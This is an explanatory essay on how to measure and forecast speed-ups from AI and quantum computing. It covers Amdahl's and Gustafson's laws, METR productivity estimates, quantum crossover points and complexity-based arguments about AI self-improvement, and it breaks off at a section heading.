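# Which problems more capable AI will and will not speed up, and how to calibrate claims about them

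## What does it mean for AI to speed up a problem?

How much artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up research varies a great deal from one kind of problem to another, though forecasts often state that it will accelerate science as a whole. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof in moments, so a system that finds proofs faster also produces verified theorems faster. But a drug trial has to follow its patients for years, and most of that wait would remain even if AI designed the drug in an afternoon.

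The basic measure of a speed-up is the speed-up factor, which is the old time to reach a stated result divided by the new time. If a result took ten days and now takes two, the factor is 5. People also use "speed up" for gains that this ratio does not capture, and much of the disagreement over AI and science comes from confusing these different kinds of gain.

### Four meanings of "speed up"

Speeding up a problem most plainly means getting one result in less time, which is what the speed-up factor measures. Getting more results per year is different. A company that runs ten drug trials in parallel instead of one gets ten times as many results a year, but each trial takes just as long. The cost per result can also fall without any change in time, as when a laboratory replaces a data-cleaning contractor with a cheaper AI model that finishes on the same day the contractor would have.

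Some results were previously out of reach, so there is no earlier time to compare with, and people tend to guess one. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. The lab's head, Demis Hassabis, credited it with a billion years of doctoral work in a single year, a remark that Duraisamy repeats in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, a 2025 essay. Nobody was going to spend a billion years on protein structures, so the figure describes the amount of new output, not time saved on an existing plan.

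AI can also increase the speed of ordinary work more than its value. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, asked technology workers how AI had changed their output. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in the value of their work. METR had expected such a gap because people shift towards tasks that AI makes easy, even when those tasks are worth less. Both reported gains may well be too high, since people in a METR study from early 2025 overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average.

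### Task, project and field

A speed-up can also be measured at the level of a task, a project or a field. A task is one piece of work with a recognisable end, such as writing a function in a program. A project is everything needed to get the intended result, including meetings, tests and approvals. A field is all the projects on a subject. A large speed-up at one level can produce only a small one at the next.

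Suppose that writing the design code takes 20% of a chip design project's time and that AI makes the writing 20 times faster. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) calculates that the whole project would then run only 1.235 times faster. Even instant code writing would make it only 1.25 times faster. The 20% is an assumption made for the example, and agents that also help with debugging and testing would raise the share of the work that AI speeds up.

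Measurements of single tasks can also mislead because people choose the tasks. In a February 2026 note on coding agents, METR warned that a tenfold time saving on the tasks people give to AI probably does not mean ten times the value. Transcripts of AI use leave out the hours people spend working without it, and they include work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as building nice-to-have tools. In a note on how people swap one task for another, METR (2026) raised a similar doubt about Tamkin and McCrory's estimate that the Claude chatbot increases productivity by roughly 17%. That estimate takes the share of work for which people regularly use Claude, about 11% by wages, and applies a fivefold speed-up to all of it. METR considers the fivefold figure plausible for the particular requests people type in, but much less plausible for everything else in the same job category.

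*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) cites 2025 records from more than 10,000 software developers on 1,255 teams. The developers wrote more code, but their companies delivered software no faster. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so the result is a poor guide to the size of today's gain, but it does show that developers can write code faster without their companies delivering software faster.

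Evidence on whole fields is thinner. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examined papers on a large public preprint archive and found that output per author had risen since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Most of the rise came from larger teams of coauthors, which let one paper count for more people. The papers did not seem to contain more results, judging by their figures, tables and theorems. *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* (Programmable Mutter) describes other research that links AI use to more papers and faster promotion for individual scientists, but also to a narrower set of questions across the field. Those links are associations, and ambitious scientists may simply adopt AI sooner.

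Counting papers is a doubtful way to measure progress. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in The Transmitter, point out that the number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015 while progress held steady or slowed. Hardly anyone would argue that progress grew 500-fold, even if they dispute how Kapoor and Narayanan measure it.

### Amdahl's law

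The arithmetic behind these losses is a rule from computer engineering. Take a job that used to last one unit of time. Let p be the share of that time that went on work AI can accelerate, and let s be the speed-up of that work. The accelerated part now takes p/s, and the rest still takes 1 − p. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the speed-up of the whole job:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows without bound, p/s approaches zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). The speedup from a tool that leaves the remaining work unchanged cannot exceed this limit.

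| Share of the work accelerated (p) | Whole-job speed-up when s = 10 | Whole-job speed-up when s is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.17 | 100 |

If AI accelerates half the work, replacing a tool that does that half ten times faster with an infinitely fast one raises the overall speedup from 1.82 to 2, a difference few people would notice. If AI accelerates 99% of the work, the same replacement multiplies the overall speedup by about eleven. Better AI therefore helps most where AI already handles nearly everything. Elsewhere, a forecaster usually learns more by finding out p, the share of the work AI accelerates, than by arguing about s, how much faster AI makes that share.

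Amdahl (1967) considered how much faster computers could run with many processors. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in production runs went on data housekeeping, which appeared to be serial, meaning that each step must wait for the one before. Extra processors cannot speed up serial steps, so a 40% share would limit the overall speedup to 2.5 times. Amdahl allowed that a dedicated machine might halve the housekeeping, thought a cut to a third highly improbable, and put the limit at five to seven times. His paper contains no equations, and the formula known as Amdahl's law came later.

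Real projects have many steps, each with its own speed-up. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) gives the general form, in which each w is a step's share of the old time:

S = 1 / (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + …)

This version is useful because AI can make some steps slower. Suppose that drafting and checking each take half of a job. AI drafts ten times faster, but its drafts take twice as long to check. The job then takes 0.05 + 1 = 1.05 times as long as it did without AI, or 5% longer. The time and money needed to find out whether a proposed answer is right can cancel the whole gain.

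The formula also treats the steps as if they happen one after another. In most workplaces they overlap, and then speeding up a step that nobody was waiting for saves no time.

### Two ways past the ceiling

Amdahl's law holds the list of steps fixed. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) lists a fixed split between serial and parallel work as one of the formula's assumptions, but in research that split can change.

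One way past the ceiling is to drop a step. Duraisamy notes that mapping one protein's structure used to take a doctoral thesis, and AlphaFold predicts it in seconds. For many purposes scientists can now skip the laboratory method, which did not itself get faster. They can do so only because AlphaFold learned from existing structures that took, by Duraisamy's guess, 100,000 years of doctoral work to produce, and few fields have a similar stock of data.

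A milder way to escape a bottleneck is to repeat the slow step fewer times. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) divide research into four stages (generating questions, ideas and designs, then testing them) and multiply the stages' productivities together. In such a model, better designs raise what each test yields, so better thinking can reduce the number of slow tests even if each test takes as long as before. Amdahl himself conceded that engineers had overcome one bottleneck after another, and that it was difficult to foresee how they would overcome the next.

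The other way is to use the gain to do more instead of finishing sooner. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors. The serial share of his programs was 0.4 to 0.8 percent, for which Amdahl's formula allows only about 110 to 200. Gustafson had let the problems grow. Engineers who get a faster machine rarely rerun the old simulation on it; they choose a finer grid and wait about as long as they used to. Gustafson's law describes that case:

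Scaled speed-up = (1 − p′) + p′ × N

Here N is the number of processors and p′ is the parallel share of the time on the new machine.

Gustafson presented this as a correction to Amdahl, but *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* shows that the two formulas agree once both measure the shares on the same machine. The remaining dispute is whether anyone wanted the bigger job. If serial work fills 60% of the time in a run on ten processors, Gustafson's formula gives a speedup of 0.6 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6. A single processor would take 4.6 times as long to do the same job, and the serial part would take up 0.6/4.6, or 13%, of that time. With a serial share of 13%, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 4.6.

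The same question arises in office work. METR imagines a software engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests (packages of code changes for colleagues to review), each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request. The same work now takes six hours, a speed-up of 1.33, which is Amdahl's answer for p = 0.5 and s = 2. If the engineer still works eight hours and produces four documents and eight pull requests, that output would have taken twelve hours without AI. The speed-up is then 1.5, which is Gustafson's answer. METR places the true gain in value between the two, provided the engineer divides the day sensibly.

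The gap between METR's three measures of speedup widens as the tool improves. If the time needed for a pull request falls from five hours to one, the same engineer on the same day has a speedup of 1.67 on the old work, 2.24 in value and 3 on the new work. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people take on only because AI has made it quick. Someone waiting for one particular result, such as the outcome of a drug trial, gets nothing from the extra output.

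### What fills the slow share

The value of p depends on what a field spends its time on. Duraisamy, who works on turbulence, sorts the obstacles into five groups: deep intelligence, routine labour, experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and verification and regulation. Two of these groups combine obstacles that are better separated when judging AI. AI can use existing data, such as the protein structures, immediately, but a physical experiment still has to run. Verification can mean a proof checker that answers in milliseconds, whereas regulation can mean waiting for an aviation regulator to decide. A more useful list for judging AI is therefore reasoning, routine labour, data, physical experiment, and institutions, which cover funding, approval and everything else that waits on other people's decisions. AI acts most directly on reasoning and routine labour.

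Duraisamy guesses that AI can address perhaps 90% of what holds back pure mathematics and perhaps 30% of what holds back commercial aviation, where prototypes, physical tests, certification and new factories account for much of the rest. If those guesses are right, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to 10 times in mathematics and about 1.4 times in aviation. He adds that the proportions could shift once AI crosses some threshold. But aviation's share would have to triple to 90% to allow a tenfold speedup, and prototypes and certification seem unlikely to shrink that much.

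When p is close to 100%, small differences in it greatly change the maximum speedup. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has predicted that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. Liang calls this consistent with Amdahl's law if about 90% of scientific labour is routine. But 90% gives only the ten-year end of the forecast, and five years would require 95%. Nobody has measured the routine share of biology precisely enough to tell whether it is 90% or 95%. Liang also treats physical delays as a separate limit, since clinical trials would take years even if AI designed the perfect drug in seconds.

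Economists have applied the same calculation to entire economies. Cognitive labour accounts for roughly a third of economic output. Chad Jones, whose work Agrawal and colleagues summarise, finds that automating all of it infinitely well would raise output by only 50%, which matches Amdahl's ceiling for p = 1/3. This assumes that the tasks in an economy complement one another, so that the slowest ones hold back the rest.

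### What a complete claim contains

"AI will speed up research" leaves open almost everything above. A claim that somebody can later check has to name six things:

- the task class, meaning a set of problems alike in what they need: the same kind of input, check and physical work
- the measure, such as time per result, results per year or cost per result
- the baseline for comparison
- the size of the effect
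- the date by which it should hold
- the probability that the speaker gives it

As a made-up example, a forecaster might say there is a 70% chance that by the end of 2028 the median time to translate a mid-sized program into another programming language, with all its tests passing, will be at most a fifth of the 2025 median.

Published findings often lose some of these parts when others summarize them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate includes a task class, a measure, a baseline, a size and a date. The summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as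 quickly as a year ago. It omits the task class, so a reader could easily conclude that a new model now takes half as long to build, which METR did not find.

An estimate of the size of a speedup should also include its uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Such a range shows how much the answer depends on the method, but not how likely the true figure is to lie within it, so a forecaster who relies on the estimate still has to supply a probability.

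When forecasters state probabilities, we can check their calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many claims a 70% chance each, about 70% of them come true. We can't judge calibration from a single claim, since an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. We need many claims and a scoring rule to grade the forecasts against the outcomes. Each claim must be definite enough that two people who disagree about AI would still agree on whether it came true.

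## Which problems does quantum computing speed up?

Quantum computing is a useful precedent for judging claims about AI, because researchers have spent about thirty years working out which problems it would speed up. A large quantum computer would factor big numbers and simulate some molecules enormously faster than an ordinary ("classical") computer. It would speed up many search and optimisation problems modestly at best, and it would do most everyday computing more slowly.

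### Why trying every answer at once fails

A classical bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of both. Fifty qubits can be in a combination of all 2⁵⁰ strings of 50 zeros and ones, about a quadrillion. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has argued for years that a quantum computer does not work by testing every possible answer in parallel and then reporting the right one, though *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* notes that many popular articles give that impression. His blog's banner says that quantum computers "won't solve hard problems instantly by just trying all solutions in parallel" (Aaronson, 2026).

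The obstacle is measurement. Each string in a superposition has a weight called an amplitude, which can be positive, negative or complex. Shor's *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* explains that measuring the qubits returns one string, with a probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude, and destroys the rest of the superposition. If a programmer puts all 2ⁿ candidate answers into an equal superposition, tests each one, and then measures the qubits, the chance of seeing the right answer is 1 in 2ⁿ, as *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues, 1996) shows. This is the same as the chance of a single random guess on a classical computer.

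A useful algorithm therefore has to change the amplitudes before measurement, which it does through interference, where amplitudes add up or cancel. Shor gives a small example with two qubits. One operation turns the string 10 into an equal mix of 10 and 11, and turns 11 into the same mix with a minus sign on the 11. If the qubits start as either string alone, a measurement afterwards shows 10 half the time. If they start in the superposition "10 minus 11", the two contributions to 10 cancel and the measurement always shows 11. The hard part is making the wrong answers cancel without knowing beforehand which ones are wrong, and the largest known speedups have relied on a pattern in the problem to do this.

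### Factoring and search

Shor's factoring algorithm exploits a repeating pattern. For example, to factor 15, we can divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and keep the remainders. These run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the period is four. Half the period is two, the second power of 7 has remainder 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are the factors, 3 and 5. For a number hundreds of digits long, the period is far too long to find by listing remainders. A quantum computer can compute the remainders for a huge range of powers in superposition, then apply the quantum Fourier transform, which cancels nearly all the amplitudes except those that reveal the period.

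Shor's algorithm factors large numbers far faster than any known classical method. *The Quantum Tortoise and the Classical Hare* (Choi, Moses and Thompson, 2023) estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit number of the kind that protects internet traffic would take about 10¹⁶ years on one classical processor, or the age of the universe on a million of them. Shor's algorithm needs only 10 to 100 million basic operations, which the paper estimates would take under a day on optimistic assumptions. A more detailed estimate by researchers at Google, in *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications* (Babbush, King and colleagues, 2025), is one week on a machine with a million physical qubits. People usually call this an exponential speed-up, though the best known classical method scales slightly better than exponentially. Nobody has proved that a fast classical method does not exist, and the evidence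 against one is that cryptographers have looked for decades without finding it.

Grover's algorithm speeds up search when there is no pattern to exploit. If one of a million closed boxes holds a prize, a classical searcher opens half a million on average, while Grover's algorithm needs about a thousand steps, the square root of a million. It starts with equal amplitudes on all the boxes. Each round flips the sign of the prize box's amplitude and then converts that difference in sign into a difference in size, so that amplitude grows by a roughly constant amount per round. Because probability is the square of amplitude, the chance of success after k rounds grows with k², whereas a classical searcher's chance grows with k.

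Bennett and colleagues proved that no quantum algorithm can do better than this at unstructured search. They showed that a single query can make only a small difference. To make a large one, most of the machine's amplitude would already have to be on the right box, which would require knowing in advance which box that is. The proof dates from 1994, two years before Grover published the algorithm that reaches the limit.

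The proof rules out a faster method only for brute-force search, where an algorithm can test whether an answer is right but can't use any knowledge of how the test works. Bennett and colleagues stress that a faster method might still exist for a particular hard problem if it exploited the problem's structure.

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a conjecture that Aaronson had posed with Andris Ambainis. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, explains that it concerns yes-or-no questions about random strings of zeros and ones. For nearly all such strings, a classical computer can estimate the quantum computer's answer without exponentially more reads of the data. The theorem applies only to the number of reads, not to total computing time. Aaronson said it has no effect on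 factoring, which relies on a periodic pattern, or on simulating physics and chemistry. He was replying to a computer scientist who had announced online that it killed the dream of quantum supremacy. Even on random data, exponential gains remain possible for some problems that require finding a solution rather than answering yes or no.

### The crossover point

An algorithm with fewer steps can still take longer if each step is slow, and quantum steps are very slow. Qubits are fragile, so a reliable machine has to spread each "logical" qubit over many physical ones and correct errors continually. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2021) estimates that one basic logic operation would take about 170 microseconds on such a machine. A classical chip does a comparable operation in well under a nanosecond, with a few transistors.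 The paper puts the gap at roughly ten billion to one, counting both the time and the hardware each operation uses.

The crossover point is the problem size above which the method with better scaling but slower steps becomes the faster one. Suppose both machines solve a problem by evaluating the same function many times, such as a test of whether a candidate answer is right. Let N be the number of evaluations, or calls, that the quantum computer needs, and let the classical computer need Nᵏ. For Grover's algorithm k is 2. Let M be the number of basic operations in each call, and let t_q and t_c be the time per operation on the quantum and the classical machine. The total times are:

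Classical time = Nᵏ × M × t_c

Quantum time = N × M × t_q

The quantum computer wins when N × M × t_q is less than Nᵏ × M × t_c. Dividing both sides by N × M × t_c leaves t_q/t_c < Nᵏ⁻¹, or:

N > (t_q / t_c)^(1/(k − 1))

The crossover point doesn't depend on the number of operations per call, M, but the running time at that point does. The table shows the formula's results for a speed gap of 10¹⁰ between the two machines. The last column assumes that each quantum call takes a millisecond.

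| Gain | Quantum calls at crossover | Classical calls at crossover | Running time at crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (k = 2) | 10 billion | 10²⁰ | 116 days |
| Cubic (k = 3) | 100,000 | 10¹⁵ | 100 seconds |
| Quartic (k = 4) | about 2,150 | about 2 × 10¹³ | about 2 seconds |

A quadratic speedup gives no advantage on jobs that would take the quantum computer less than 116 days, but a quartic speedup gives one almost immediately.

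Choi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to searching a text, for example looking for one DNA sequence in a genome. They assume that classical computers are a million times faster than quantum ones of similar cost. Grover's algorithm is then faster only if the square root of the text's length exceeds a million, which means the text must have more than 10¹² letters. A human genome has a few billion letters, so the text would have to contain hundreds of genomes. The assumed million-fold gap is also generous to quantum computers. With a gap of 10¹⁰, the text would need more than 10²⁰ letters.

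Choi and colleagues say a quantum computer has a "quantum economic advantage" when it beats any classical computer of similar cost. It might have this advantage even if it loses to the world's best supercomputer. Anyone deciding whether to use a quantum computer should care about the similar-cost comparison, but most headlines about quantum advantage use the supercomputer as the baseline.

### Can a quadratic gain ever pay?

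Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, asked how complicated each call could be if a quantum computer had to outperform a classical one within a million seconds, which they round to two weeks. Their assumptions favoured the quantum computer. They compared a single classical chip, with about as many transistors as Nvidia's A100 AI processor, with a hypothetical quantum computer of the coming decades. That machine had 10,000 error-corrected qubits, took 10 microseconds per operation, and could operate on all its qubits at once and connect any pair of them. No known error-correction scheme offers those last two abilities without a serious slowdown. Their comparison also left out several other overheads of quantum computing.

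| Gain | Binary logic operations | 16-bit floating-point operations | 32-bit integer operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 68 | 0.2 | 0.003 |
| Cubic | 12.5 million | 45,800 | 1,630 |
| Quartic | 712 million | 2.8 million | 130,000 |

Each entry is the maximum number of operations a call can contain for the quantum computer to beat a classical one within the time limit. An entry below 1 means that even one operation is too many.

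The 68 follows from the crossover formula. The imagined machine does about 2.35 million binary operations a second, or 2.35 trillion before the deadline. The classical chip is about 33 billion times faster, so the crossover is at 33 billion calls. Dividing 2.35 trillion operations by 33 billion calls gives roughly 70 operations per call. (A separate table in the paper lists a quantum rate ten times lower, which would allow less than one operation per call.) Hoefler and colleagues consider 68 too few for any non-trivial application and conclude that a useful quantum algorithm needs at least a cubic or quartic speedup.

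They add that this conclusion would survive improvements of several orders of magnitude in quantum hardware. Their formula makes that doubtful for a machine better than the one they imagined. With a quadratic speedup, the number of binary operations allowed per call grows with the square of the quantum computer's speed, so a machine a hundred times faster than theirs would be allowed 680,000 instead of 68. The conclusion holds because the imagined machine is already far ahead of any that exists, and because a real user could buy more than one classical chip.

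The 2021 paper by Babbush and colleagues examines simulated annealing, a common optimisation method that makes random changes to a candidate solution and mostly keeps the good ones. For a problem with 512 variables, a quantum version with a quadratic gain would need to run for 320 days to catch up with a single classical processor core. But little of the work in annealing is serial in Amdahl's sense, so it is easy to divide among many processors. If the classical side uses enough of them to run a million times faster, the quantum computer would need 880,000 years to catch up. With a quartic gain, it would need 4.9 hours against the same classical speed.

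The difference is so large because the break-even time for a quadratic speed-up grows in proportion to the speed that extra processors add to the classical computation, while for a quartic speed-up it grows only with the cube root of that speed. Making the classical computation a million times faster therefore lengthens the quartic break-even time a hundredfold. Nobody expects a quartic speed-up for annealing, and Babbush and colleagues use it only for comparison. They also find that quadratic speed-ups could become practical if error-corrected operations ran a thousand times faster than they projected. The annealing problem would then take 7.7 hours to break even against classical computation sped up a thousandfold, but they think making the operations that fast would probably require a significant breakthrough.

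### Getting the data in

Quantum computers would also be slow to load data. Even under the optimistic assumptions of Hoefler and colleagues, a quantum computer would read one billion bits a second, a ten-thousandth of the classical chip's rate. Loading a terabyte would take it more than two hours, compared with less than a second for the chip. A classical computer could often finish the whole job before the quantum computer had loaded the data. Hoefler and colleagues conclude that quantum computers will suit problems that need a lot of computing on little data.

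The genome search has the same limit. Reading the DNA into the machine takes as many steps as searching it classically, so the square-root gain disappears. Choi and colleagues note that the gain can survive if someone runs many searches on the same data. Loading data can undo even an exponential gain. In 2009, three researchers published a quantum algorithm for solving systems of linear equations, a common task in science and engineering. It is exponentially faster than known classical methods, but only if the machine can calculate the equations' coefficients as it goes and the user needs just a sample or summary of the solution. The paper has over 4,000 citations, but Babbush and colleagues know of no promising real-world use in which the algorithm keeps a better-than-quadratic gain.

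The press still repeats mistakes about loading data into quantum computers. In early 2026, popular articles reported a new algorithm that could break 2,048-bit encryption with only 5,000 physical qubits. Its inventors proposed to calculate the remainders in Shor's algorithm on a classical computer and load them into the quantum one. Aaronson (2026) pointed out in *Before we start on quantum* and the blog posts around it that there are exponentially many remainders, so calculating and loading them takes exponential time. The method can look good on tiny numbers, but it is hopelessly slow on numbers as large as those used in encryption.

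Taking crossover and loading together, Hoefler and colleagues sort the proposed uses as follows:

- **Promising:** simulating quantum systems in chemistry, materials science and physics, and breaking codes with Shor's algorithm.
- **Promising only in special cases:** solving highly structured linear equations.
- **Unpromising with current algorithms:** searching databases, many methods of training machine-learning models, drug design and protein folding with Grover's algorithm, Monte Carlo simulation (estimating a quantity from many random trials), and modelling turbulence, weather and climate.

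Aaronson gave a very similar list in December 2025 and said that, in broad outline, it had hardly changed in a quarter century. Hardware improved a lot over that period, especially in 2025, but better hardware makes the listed uses more feasible without adding new ones.

### Where applications stall

Babbush and colleagues divide the path from an idea to a working application into five stages:

1. Someone discovers a quantum algorithm in an abstract setting.
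2. Researchers find concrete instances of a problem on which it should beat the best classical methods.
3. They show that the advantage holds for a real-world problem.
4. Engineers optimise the algorithm and work out exactly how many qubits and operations it needs.
5. Somebody deploys it.

Most work stalls at stages two and three. At stage two, researchers often know that a quantum algorithm beats classical ones on the hardest inputs but have no way to produce those inputs, and the ones they can produce tend to be easy. Classical computers can simulate a quantum state unless it is very complex, but complex states often behave so randomly that the quantities people want settle near a predictable average, which a classical program can simply output. Babbush and colleagues list only 15 problems for which they know of a large supply of instances with a better-than-quadratic speedup.

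Classical algorithms also keep improving. IBM and the quantum computing company D-Wave both claimed quantum advantages in 2024, and other groups soon challenged the claims with fairly standard classical methods. A quantum algorithm for recommending products to customers appeared exponentially faster than any classical one, until researchers found a classical algorithm with comparable performance.

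Stage three requires a real problem that meets the algorithm's conditions, and researchers have found very few outside code-breaking and quantum simulation. In the experience of Babbush and colleagues, asking companies for their hardest problem and then looking for a quantum solution is "rarely fruitful". They recommend starting from an algorithm with a known gain and searching for problems that fit it. Even when a problem fits, solving it may not remove the bottleneck. A quantum computer might simulate candidate drugs very well, but the bottleneck for drug companies is evidence that candidates are safe and effective in people, which only clinical trials supply.

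Stage five was still empty in December 2025, when Babbush and colleagues reported that no quantum application had yet run on hardware with a conclusive advantage on a problem of real-world consequence. *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* (IBM, 2026) describes three new demonstrations with outside partners, which IBM announced on 30 July 2026. In one, physicists simulated the behaviour of materials on up to 74 qubits, a task on which IBM states that several leading classical methods failed to give consistent answers. Another drew random samples from a quantum circuit, with built-in checks that put a lower limit on the accuracy of the result. IBM also supports a public tracker where anyone can challenge such claims with a better classical method. *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'* (Greene, 2026) reported this challenge as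 a dare.

These demonstrations are stronger than those of 2024, mainly because of the checks, but they do not fill stage five. In *IBM Quantum and the race to make scientific advantage useful to industry* (November 2026), the technology analyst Dave Vellante wrote that people generally accept IBM's claim relative to present classical methods, but that effects on industry are still years away. He wrote that IBM's target for demonstrating those effects is 2028. Classical methods quickly caught up with earlier claims, so some of the July results may not last either.

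### The case for expecting surprises

Optimists reply that a list drawn up before anyone has a large quantum computer is bound to be too short. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove in *The vast world of quantum advantage* that some quantum advantages cannot be predicted with classical resources alone, so people would have to discover them by building quantum computers and experimenting with them. The history of classical computing gives the optimists some support. Babbush and colleagues point out that theorists struggled to explain the power of the simplex method (a standard way to solve planning problems) and of neural networks, and that engineers learned how well both worked by running them at scale.

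Huang and colleagues say an ideal quantum advantage would have five properties: good evidence for it in advance, a gain on typical instances instead of rare ones, resistance to noise, answers that someone can check, and practical value to a user who does not care how the machine works. They think finding new advantages with all five remains a grand challenge. Shor's algorithm comes close, but its main use is breaking codes, and replacing those codes with quantum-resistant ones would remove most of its value.

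The proof establishes that unpredictable advantages exist, but not that they are common or useful. Aaronson's list has long been stable, but this is only weak evidence against many new uses appearing, since nobody has had a large quantum computer to experiment on. A forecaster can reasonably leave some probability for uses no one has thought of, but that is no reason to predict a speed-up in any particular field where the known algorithms fall short, such as weather forecasting or logistics.

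### Four questions for any accelerator

The quantum case suggests four questions to ask about any technology claimed to solve problems faster, but AI works so differently that the answers for quantum computing may not apply to it.

Anyone who claims a large gain should be able to name the structure in the problem that makes it possible. The next question is how many problems that people want solved have that structure.

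**What overhead does it add?** A fair comparison tests a quantum computer on problem sizes that occur in practice, against the best alternative for the same money, including many cheap machines working in parallel.

A faster solver doesn't help if the input data doesn't exist yet, or if collecting and loading it takes longer than the old method took to finish.

Babbush and colleagues argue that a quantum computer's answer is almost never useful if nobody can check it. If a fake answer would work just as well in practice, faking it is cheaper than building a quantum computer, and if it would work worse, the difference in results is itself a check. Factoring is easy to check by multiplying the factors. A simulation of a material is harder to check. A second quantum computer can repeat the calculation, or a laboratory can make the material and measure it, though the laboratory work may take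 far longer than the simulation did. In Google's best-known demonstration, its Willow processor sampled from a random 103-qubit circuit in minutes, a task that would take a classical computer longer than the age of the universe, but even another quantum computer could not efficiently confirm that the samples were right.

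## Does computational complexity limit more capable AI?

Computational complexity theory studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. The theory sets limits that no solver can pass, but they cover too few real tasks to support the argument, made by several writers, that a very capable AI would hit the same limits as people and so change little. Many of the other supposed limits are conjectures, and in October 2026 AI systems disproved one of the best known.

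### What makes a problem hard

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, since 300 people form only 44,850 pairs. Finding one is much harder, because even 1,000 users form more than 10²⁶³ possible groups of 300, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all.

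The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some method can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as N² or N³. Computer scientists call this polynomial growth and consider such methods efficient. The class NP contains the problems where someone can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Everything in P is also in NP, but nobody knows whether everything in NP is also in P. The friends problem is one of many "NP-complete" problems, which also include colouring a map with three colours. A fast method for any of them would give a fast method for everything in NP. Problems at least as hard as these are "NP-hard".

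These classes describe the worst case, meaning the most difficult input of each size. A problem can be NP-complete even if nearly all the inputs people care about are easy.

For some problems, researchers have proved a lower bound, a minimum amount of work for any method, including an AI's, that uses certain operations. For example, sorting a million items by comparing them two at a time takes at least 18 million comparisons in the worst case, and no AI will ever do it with fewer. But a program that sorts whole numbers can group them by their digits instead of comparing them, and then the bound doesn't apply.

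More often, researchers call a problem hard only because nobody has found a fast method. Strong lower bounds were very rare until AI systems began to prove them. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), another post on Computational Complexity, explains a bound that Anthropic released in November. It concerns the permanent, a sum of products calculated from a square table of numbers. Any method that uses only addition and multiplication needs more than polynomially many steps to compute it. The determinant is the same sum with some of the products subtracted, yet it is easy to compute. OpenAI proved a slightly weaker bound the same day. It also proved that multiplying two N × N tables of numbers takes about N^2.25 operations and that no method can improve on that exponent, which Aaronson (2026) reported with astonishment in a blog post of 25 November. These bounds will apply to more capable AI too.

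### The argument that hardness caps AI

The writer Ramez Naam used complexity to argue against a sudden leap in machine intelligence. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes Naam at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI* and sets out the premises that such an argument needs:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are in hard classes such as NP-complete.
2. Anyone can solve hard problems only when they are small.
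3. The best solver can therefore handle only slightly larger problems than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards.
5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.

If all five hold, even many superhuman AIs together would have only small effects.

Naam's best-known example is an AI that designs its successor. Suppose that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its ability, and that a team of ability 1 can just manage to design a mind of ability 1. A mind of ability 2 can do twice as much design work, which is enough to design a mind of ability √2, or about 1.41. That is about 70% of the designer's ability, so each generation would be worse than the last.

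Naam's example is inconsistent with its own starting point. The AI is twice as able as the team that built it, so if the team has ability 1, the AI has ability 2. In the same time, the AI could design a mind of ability 2 × √2 = 2.83, which is 41% better than itself. The following generations would reach 3.36, 3.67 and 3.83, approaching 4. In a follow-up post, Naam assumes that a mind of ability 1 can create one of ability 2, and reports that ability levels off in this way for almost every non-linear difficulty that a reader tried in a spreadsheet.

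Even the levelling off depends on each generation starting from scratch with the same amount of time. If designers can build on earlier work, the total work needed still grows with the square of ability, but the work done each month grows in proportion to ability, so ability rises by the same amount every month. Gwern adds that an AI could copy itself to produce an equally able successor, and that Naam holds computing resources fixed when an AI could acquire more. The square law was an analogy from computational chemistry, and Naam offered no measurement of how quickly AI design gets harder.

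### Testing the premises

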